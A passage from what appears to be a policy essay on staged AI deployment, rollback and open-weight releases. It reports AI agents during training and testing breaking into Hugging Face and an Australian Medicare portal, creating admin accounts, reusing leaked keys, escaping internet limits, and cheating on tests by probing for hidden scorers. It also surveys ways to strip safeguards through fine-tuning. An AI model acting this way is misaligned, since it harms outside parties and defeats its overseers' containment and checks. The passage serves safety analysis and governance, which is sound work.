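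The agent had stopped long before then, but the portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. For the last 34 of those days, OpenAI knew that an attacker could get in. Anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. When an agent breaks into someone else's system, a late warning therefore prolongs the risk that others will break in too, even if the developer never runs the agent again.

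The first warning was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had no evidence that credentials had been accessed, but it later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. A briefing prepared for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated the earlier version and described the incident as low impact. OpenAI may have learned more after sending the email, but Australian officials still depended on its report to judge how serious the breach was, much as American regulators had depended on Cruise's.

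OpenAI's review found less serious activity at three other Australian public bodies. At one of them, the agents tried to get past access controls and failed. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it should have responded better.

Other developers had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the first of them in April. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, says Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Anthropic's breaches had begun a month earlier, although the report calls the Gemini incident the first known case of its kind.

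| Incident | First unauthorized action (2026) | Developer knew | Public disclosure | Detection delay | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Up to 55 days | Information Age, Cyprus Mail |
| Anthropic models at three organizations | April | By 30 July | 30 July | Up to about 4 months | Anadolu Agency |
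| Gemini at three companies | May | By September | September | Up to about 4 months | bzh.life |

The delays for Anthropic and Google are upper limits, since each company may have known well before the public did. The Hugging Face delay depends on the start date. It was more than two months if counted from 13 May, when an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to search for a file.

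To limit the harm, a release stage would have to last longer than these delays in detection. The first stage of GPT-6 Astra's general release lasted a few days, which is shorter than even the nine-day delay. Mythos Preview was limited to its first partners for 56 days. If its developer had taken 55 days to discover a harm, as OpenAI may have with Medicare, it would have discovered it one day before giving more organizations access.

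The table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it can include only incidents that somebody found. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face in nine days because Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and other agents had set off an alert inside OpenAI. Without that incident, OpenAI might never have searched its old records and found the Medicare breach. Any breach that is still undiscovered will take longer to detect than the time that has already passed since it happened. A developer that bases the length of its stages on known incidents will therefore tend to make the stages too short.

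### Training, testing and internal use as stages

All four incidents happened during training or testing, so a safety argument that begins at public release doesn't cover them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk process to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The internal cases are those where the risk comes from models getting around oversight, and the Hugging Face attack seems to be one of the kind intended. But a research model that the company will never release has no release decision at which someone must argue that it is safe.

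The simple harm model used earlier has the same gap. It measures exposure in user-days, so it would assign zero exposure to the research model, which had no outside users. For agents, a better measure would combine how many are running, for how long, and which systems they could reach. By that measure, the test involved a lot of exposure. OpenAI's experiments that week launched tens of thousands of agents, and once some of them had internet access, the people exposed included anyone with an account or server those agents could get into.

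In OpenAI's test, the more dangerous version of its models ran first, because the company had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. People usually assume that the early stages of a staged deployment are safer. The test version also had less monitoring than the public version would have had. When OpenAI later ran the same evaluation with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

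OpenAI had a good reason to test without safeguards. A developer that never sees a model's full ability can't tell which functions to restrict, and the decision to rate Astra at the Critical level depended on such tests. But the developer has to treat a test like this as a deployment, starting with a small number of agents, monitoring every run, and deciding before each increase whether to go ahead.

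### What the shutdown left behind

On 19 July, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's shutdown ended their activity there. The company stopped the active tests, then removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. By 23 July it had reportedly stopped all work with that family of research models. Six days later it found and shut down one more version.

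This took ten days from the first alert, although OpenAI owned every copy. A developer can control a model only where it knows the model is running. Keeping track of this may be harder for a research organization than for a public service, because many teams start their own experiments with slightly different versions.

Stopping only the model most responsible would not have been enough either. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services.

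Others had to repair the damage outside OpenAI. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also recommended that its users replace their access tokens and check their accounts. Some agents had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, and deleting a public dataset does not remove copies that others have already made.

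OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data. Services Australia had to assign a technical team to the portal's code and began planning to retire the portal. None of the people affected had agreed to take part in a test. Most had no relationship with OpenAI that would have given them a reason to watch for trouble, whereas early testers of a new ChatGPT version have at least chosen to use ChatGPT.

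Safeguards on other models made it harder for Hugging Face to investigate the attack. It first tried to use commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its program for vetted security users. Developers could arrange such access in advance and include a way for victims of an attack to get help within an hour.

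The damage from these incidents was small by the standards of major data breaches, but OpenAI's precautions did little to limit it. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and the Medicare portal held no patient records. The agents were searching for clues about a scorer or a figure for a report, and they moved on from Hugging Face partly because they didn't find what they were looking for. Agents with the same access and a goal that required deleting data could have done far more harm, so these incidents are poor evidence of how bad the next one could be.

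### Problems that internal stages caught

Internal stages have also prevented harm, as when OpenAI paused its staff's use of the model built for long tasks until it had added monitoring. In late September, OpenAI held back a version of Astra that had failed its safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. OpenAI had planned to release this version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

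A stop before release is a much stronger defense than a rollback. OpenAI withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update within days, but by then people had had about 2 billion user-days of access to it. GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped before release, so no customers had built products on it or become attached to it, and nobody outside the company could have saved dangerous answers from it. OpenAI also didn't need to work out which users to cut off, the problem that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone.

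Such a stop also costs less, so a company should be more willing to make it on weak evidence. OpenAI gave up or delayed the income from an October release but could keep selling the existing Astra. If the test results turn out to be a false alarm, the company can release the model later, with little harm beyond the delay.

These advantages depend on keeping the model contained during the internal stage and on what the tests check for. By September, OpenAI knew from the summer's incidents to check whether a model would exceed its permissions. The same fault had appeared in training that spring, but nobody with the authority to stop the runs had understood it. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI could act on a hazard it had learned to recognize. That is an improvement, but it is little evidence of how the company would handle a kind of fault it had not seen before.

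### Pauses in training

The incidents also led OpenAI to intervene at an even earlier stage, by halting training on some models. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the security of its research systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

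OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers internal use with tools. Anthropic reported in an August post that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The August measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to the discovery that agents had probed U.S. government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards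 in place.

A second pause within two months suggests that the first repairs were insufficient, but also that OpenAI had become more willing to stop. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An agent that keeps looking for a way out will test every barrier, so developers also have to train models to give up on impossible tasks and monitor for those that don't. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for recognizing a broken task and stopping safely.

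### Safety cases for training

A pause needs a standard for when it can end, and a safety case could provide one. Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and they count training and fine-tuning as development. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs continue. Only a law or an agreement among developers would bind its competitors to this requirement.

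Making the case again during training is important because a model changes as it learns. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that severe forms of unauthorized communication between agents had become more frequent as the run went on. Elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the test systems, had also become more frequent, and the training had rewarded it. A case based on the model's behavior in the first week would have become less accurate as training continued.

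The five conditions for staged deployment could supply much of the content. The developer would show which systems the agents could reach if the sandbox failed, and would run only a few agents until monitors had covered a full-length task. It would name the people responsible for responding to alerts at night, and give them authority to stop the run without proving that the danger is real. It would keep a complete list of the model's saved versions. It would also estimate the worst damage the agents could do to outsiders before being stopped, and have contacts ready at the companies most likely to need a warning.

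Much of the evidence would have to come from testing partly trained models, sometimes with safeguards off, and the Hugging Face attack happened during such a test. A developer would therefore need a smaller safety case for the test itself, based mainly on containment and monitoring, before it could gather evidence for continuing the training run. This would slow research. OpenAI has described the costs and delays of its own precautions as significant, and a company that expects a competitor to keep training will find such costs and delays harder to accept.

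## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

OpenAI took ten days to find and stop every version of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and it could stop them because they all ran on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the parameters set by training) can no longer do this. Anyone can download the files, run the model on their own machines and share it, and the developer can't see what they do with it. This is why *Deployment corrections* left out open-weight models, and why the EU Code's option of withholding the parameters "initially" can only postpone the problem.

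Staged deployment is still useful before the weights are published, while the developer serves the model itself and can withdraw it. Once the weights are published, the developer permanently loses the control that staging and rollback depend on.

### What publication ends

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, concludes that a "wholesale rollback" of published weights is impossible. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but determined people can still get it from someone who saved a copy.

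To apply the simple harm model used earlier, suppose a developer removes an open-weight model from every download site after four days, and 90 percent of its 1 million users stop using it. The other 100,000 keep using their copies for three years. The first four days account for 4 million user-days of exposure, and the three years after the withdrawal add about 110 million. The takedown still prevents roughly nine-tenths of the later exposure. But some people will keep the model because of whatever led the developer to withdraw it, so the remaining users are not a random tenth of the original group.

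Patches have the same weakness. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and attackers have a strong incentive to keep the old one.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A filter that runs alongside the model works only if the user chooses to run it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, but further training can undo this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its November 2025 update, reports that fewer than 100 training examples are enough to reverse several such techniques. A developer's tests of its published model therefore reveal little about the versions other people will make from it.

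Hazards are also harder to detect in open-weight models. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and Anthropic checks conversations with Claude for misuse, but nobody keeps such records for all use of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts a served model, which the developer could correct after outsiders found it excessively sycophantic, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had a fault like GPT-4o's, OpenAI would have to learn of it from what users chose to post, and could then only advise them to stop using the model.

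### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2

In mid-April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, which they had made by further training an open model from the French company Mistral. They deleted it within hours because they had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

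404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that by then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again. One copy went up on 16 April. More than two years later, in July 2026, that copy's Hugging Face page, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Microsoft removed its own copies faster than OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, but if response time is measured until all affected users have stopped using the model, Microsoft's response is still incomplete.

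The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest from people who assumed the model was toxic. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, kept offering it and had a testing firm, Vijil, run the kind of toxicity test Microsoft had skipped. On 9,900 prompts, WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, where higher is better, and the Mistral model it was based on scored 89.46.

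So WizardLM-2 would probably have passed, and the episode is evidence about recall rather than harm. OctoAI's test was also narrow. It looked for insults, threats, profanity and similar content, and only 50 of the prompts were deliberate attacks. WizardLM-2 failed two of those, while the two models OctoAI compared it with failed none. OctoAI was also selling access to the model, so it had a reason to want a good result.

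Microsoft had a suitable rule, but a team forgot to follow it. With a served model, that mistake would be embarrassing, but someone could fix it the same afternoon. Because nobody can reverse the release of model weights, the company should make it impossible to publish them before the tests are complete, for example by giving publishing credentials only to the staff who confirm completion.

### GPT-2's staged release in 2019

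OpenAI tried to stage an irreversible release with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. When it announced the model on 14 February 2019, it withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It then published larger and larger versions.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version published |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
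| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Unlike the stages of a web service rollout, these stages increased the model's ability without limiting the number of users. Anyone could download each version, and OpenAI could not take it back if it went wrong. Experience with a small version could establish an upper limit on how dangerous the next one would be only if the danger grew smoothly with size.

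Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse, including discussion on online forums, and worked with outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text the models had written. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for particular ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse.

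The credibility scores were useful because they suggested that the last release would add little to what people could already do. The lack of observed misuse was weaker evidence, because OpenAI had no records of what people did with their copies, and readers don't recognize a successful fake. OpenAI was also looking for the misuse it had predicted in February, though work on the models' biases went somewhat beyond that.

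On 22 August, two days after the third stage, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and it performed about as well as the original on standard tests. OpenAI withheld its full model for another 75 days, but the restriction had delayed public access to a model of that kind by only 189 days.

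GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, and many people later mocked OpenAI's caution. That is a little unfair, since nobody knew in February that the model would be harmless. Six months was enough to run several useful studies, and OpenAI gave up little by waiting.

### Mistral Large 4's three-week preview

Mistral allowed much less time in 2026. On 6 October it opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on its own API. It planned to publish the weights on 27 October, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. During the preview, Mistral monitored use and blocked malicious requests. It gave selected security companies and state authorities the same model with lighter filtering so that they could examine its hacking abilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model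 s otevřenými váhami*. The weights went online on 29 October.

A stage of 23 days can reveal faults that are common and easy to see. Users recognized GPT-4o's flattery in about three days, and Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards in no more time than that. Mistral's testers also had time to find some of what a lightly filtered version could do in an attack. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reports that Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, said the model had tried to get beyond its testing environment, which Mistral had expected and prevented. Since the weights were published, everyone who runs the model as an agent has had to prevent this themselves, and many will have less experience than Mistral.

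Three weeks is too short to reveal harms that develop slowly, or incidents like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI may have taken 55 days to find. A filtered preview is also a poor test of what happens after publication. Ordinary users of the preview had a monitored model that refused malicious requests, whereas after 29 October people could remove the refusals, add tools and work unobserved. Only the selected testers had anything close to that freedom, and their task was to look at cybersecurity.

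Mistral also kept changing the model, and reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 percent. If three weeks is exact, the company had about two days to test the finished version. The preview still provides some evidence about the finished version because they share most of their training. But new abilities are a likely source of new hazards, and testing the preview could not reveal any that came from the last stretch of training.

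In Mistral's tests, the published model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, slightly more than the preview and the most of any open model in the comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51 percent. These refusals are a useful protection against people who use the model as released, but not against anyone willing to spend a few hundred dollars on more training. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

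Mistral does keep some influence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that even the compressed version needs four data-center processors. Many people will therefore use the model through a hosting company, and the license requires these hosts to get a commercial agreement from Mistral. If a serious fault appeared, Mistral could ask them to stop offering the model, and a large share of ordinary users would lose access. But an attacker could rent the processors and ignore the license.

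Mistral could have learned more from the same three weeks by finishing training first. A preview before an irreversible step should start only when the developer has stopped changing the model, and it should have no fixed end date. Announcing an end date on the first day puts pressure on the company to release the model regardless of what the testers find.

### What has to replace rollback

Without rollback, the developer must show before publication that the loss will be tolerable even if some people try hard to make the model dangerous. Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical safety case has the right form, since it claims that the model is unable to do the harm. For open weights, the claim must cover every version that others could make at a realistic cost. Toh and Jain therefore think the important test is whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

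OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. To simulate a well-equipped attacker, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in two fields. For biology, they trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on hacking competitions.

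They compared the results with o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level of danger, and with other open-weight models. The maliciously trained model did worse than o3 and stayed below High. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the leading Chinese open models did about as well.

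This test is far better evidence than a refusal rate because it measures what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. The result still depends on the skill of the people playing the attacker and on the techniques available in August 2025. Because a published model stays available as those techniques improve, a developer should leave a margin for several years of progress, though it is hard to say how large that margin should be.

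Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them, which explains why a hundred examples can bring them back. So the team filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A keyword list picked out suspicious documents, and a classifier then judged them.

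The team next tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models that earlier methods had altered after their main training. The filtered models also did as well as others on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. It is also uncertain whether the result holds for a model 150 times larger, which might infer some of the missing knowledge from what it does know.

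Other researchers have tried to make safeguards hard to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks until its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of real attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to an attack, such as shuffling its training examples, could defeat defenses that had looked durable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* still described techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature.

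All of this work requires somebody to identify the danger first. OpenAI's team had to choose biology and cybersecurity before it could train for them, and a data filter needs a list of topics. Neither method would have uncovered a model's tendency to flatter people in a crisis, and it's hard to see which documents one would delete to prevent it.

Some precautions are less specific. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends detailed documentation, which lets outsiders study the system. It also describes methods for tracing a variant to the published model it came from, and for watermarking weights so that modified copies remain recognizable. These can shorten the detection delay and help warn people, but they don't stop anyone from running a copy.

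Perhaps the best generic precaution is to serve a finished model to the public for a long period, such as a year, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. The developer could roll the model back at any point during that period. By the end, millions of unvetted people would have used it in more ways than any red team could test. The developer would still need to test the model with worst-case fine-tuning, because watching people use it with filters in place can't reveal what they will do without them. A commercial objection is that a year-old model is hard to sell to anyone who can download a newer one.

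### How capabilities spread from served models

A developer keeps control of a model it serves, but the model's capabilities may still become available elsewhere. Other developers can use its answers to copy it, someone can steal the weights, or competitors can develop the same capabilities independently.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the replies. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University built an assistant called Alpaca from 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Cheap imitations like this copy a model's style more readily than its abilities, but larger efforts can copy more. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges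 per account, which might not look unusual.

Distillation could also spread a hazard that nobody has identified. If a model flatters people, another model trained on its replies will probably learn to do the same. The original developer may later discover the fault and roll its own model back, but this doesn't change the models already trained on those replies. Withholding a function from the public prevents this kind of copying as long as the vetted users are honest, because outsiders can't collect the function's outputs.

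If someone steals the weights of a served model, the developer loses control of it without having decided to publish it. The files are small enough to copy easily. A trillion parameters stored at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and takes a little over an hour to send over a one-gigabit connection. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker might get them. Sharing weights with selected users is also risky. Vetting works less well for weights than for served access, because the developer cannot cut off access to a file that users already have. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly.

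The third route, in which open-weight models catch up with closed ones, involves no wrongdoing. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. This gap is a rough limit on how much time a restricted release can provide. If a danger comes from a capability rather than a quirk of one model, people must discover it and protect themselves before open models catch up.

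The table subtracts a detection delay, and then the usual 90 days for repairing a reported software flaw, from each end of the range.

| Detection delay | Open models catch up in 4 months (120 days) | In 7 months (210 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as with the GPT-4o update | 27 days to spare | 117 days to spare |
| 55 days, the upper estimate for the Medicare breach | 25 days too late | 65 days to spare |

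Ninety days is optimistic. By 2 November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. If the estimates hold for Mythos Preview, open models would have caught up with it between early August and early November, while most of those flaws were still unpatched.

They may not hold in every case. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mistral Large 4 scored 41 percent in late October and Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same line, scored 60.9 percent. Some comparisons are also misleading. In Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, GPT-6 Astra scores 0 percent on a test of finding, reproducing and patching software flaws, and the preview of Mistral Large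 4 scores 82 percent. Astra declined some of the tasks, so its score shows that its safeguards work but doesn't measure how far ahead its abilities are.

A restricted release therefore gives developers some months to prepare, which help most when they already know what the danger is. If the hazard is unidentified, part of that time passes before anyone knows how to use it.

### The case for open release

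Defenders of open weights can argue that openness helps people find hazards. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts that open weights make it easier for researchers to detect flaws. Outsiders can look inside the model, retrain it, and run experiments that a company would not allow through its API. Openness also lets more people look for problems than any company could hire. After DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety research on a system close to the frontier. OctoAI tested WizardLM-2 within about a week, without needing permission.

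This is a good argument about detection, and it applies to hazards that nobody has thought of. But finding a flaw protects people only if somebody can remove it. When researchers find one in an open-weight model, its developer can fix the next version, but attackers also learn about a flaw that will remain in the old copies. The research may help other models more than the one under study, since developers of closed models also use the results. This is a stronger reason to publish and closely study models whose most dangerous abilities are modest than to publish the most capable model.

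The second argument is that open weights protect customers from sudden withdrawals such as Fable 5's in June. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask for continuity above all, and that with public weights "it's impossible to cut off access". Mistral adds that losing a model during a security incident is itself dangerous. Hugging Face's switch to an open model while it investigated the July attack supports this.

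Withdrawing a model can do harm, and estimates of a rollback's benefits should subtract that harm. But because open weights can't be recalled, a hospital can keep using its model after a mistaken withdrawal order, and users of a faulty model can keep using theirs after a justified one. Many of those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o would have kept it indefinitely if they could have downloaded it. A customer can get most of the protection against mistaken withdrawals by using a strong served model and keeping an older open model ready as a backup. Hugging Face needed a capable open model that day, but it didn't need the newest one.

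The third argument is probably the strongest. The 2025 report records broad agreement that people should judge an open release by its "marginal" risk, meaning how much it raises a danger compared with what is already available. When Mistral opened its preview, Tom's Hardware listed five Chinese models with downloadable weights that scored higher on a general index of ability. Refusing to publish Mistral Large 4 would not have made any of them unavailable. Anthropic defended Fable 5 similarly by showing that weaker models could reproduce the reported behavior. In 2024 the NTIA, a U.S. government agency, likewise concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to be able to monitor them and act later.

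Unlike most safety claims, this argument doesn't require a list of dangers, so it also applies to some hazards that nobody has identified. If a new kind of misuse requires only general ability, and more capable models are already public, then releasing a less capable one adds little risk.

Comparing models' abilities doesn't reveal hazards that belong to a particular model. Two models with equal scores may differ in how readily they flatter people or in what they do when they meet a barrier. General scores can also hide an advantage in one field. The preview of Mistral Large 4 trailed five open models overall but had the highest score of any model on the test of finding and patching flaws.

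Small additions to risk also accumulate. If each of ten releases makes some kind of attack 5 percent more common than it was before, that attack is 63 percent more common after the tenth, although every developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor. Because nobody can recall the earlier models, the baseline risk against which each new release is compared can only rise. The first developer to publish a model at a new level of ability cannot rely on such a comparison, so it has to show that the total risk is acceptable, allowing for whatever its tests have missed.
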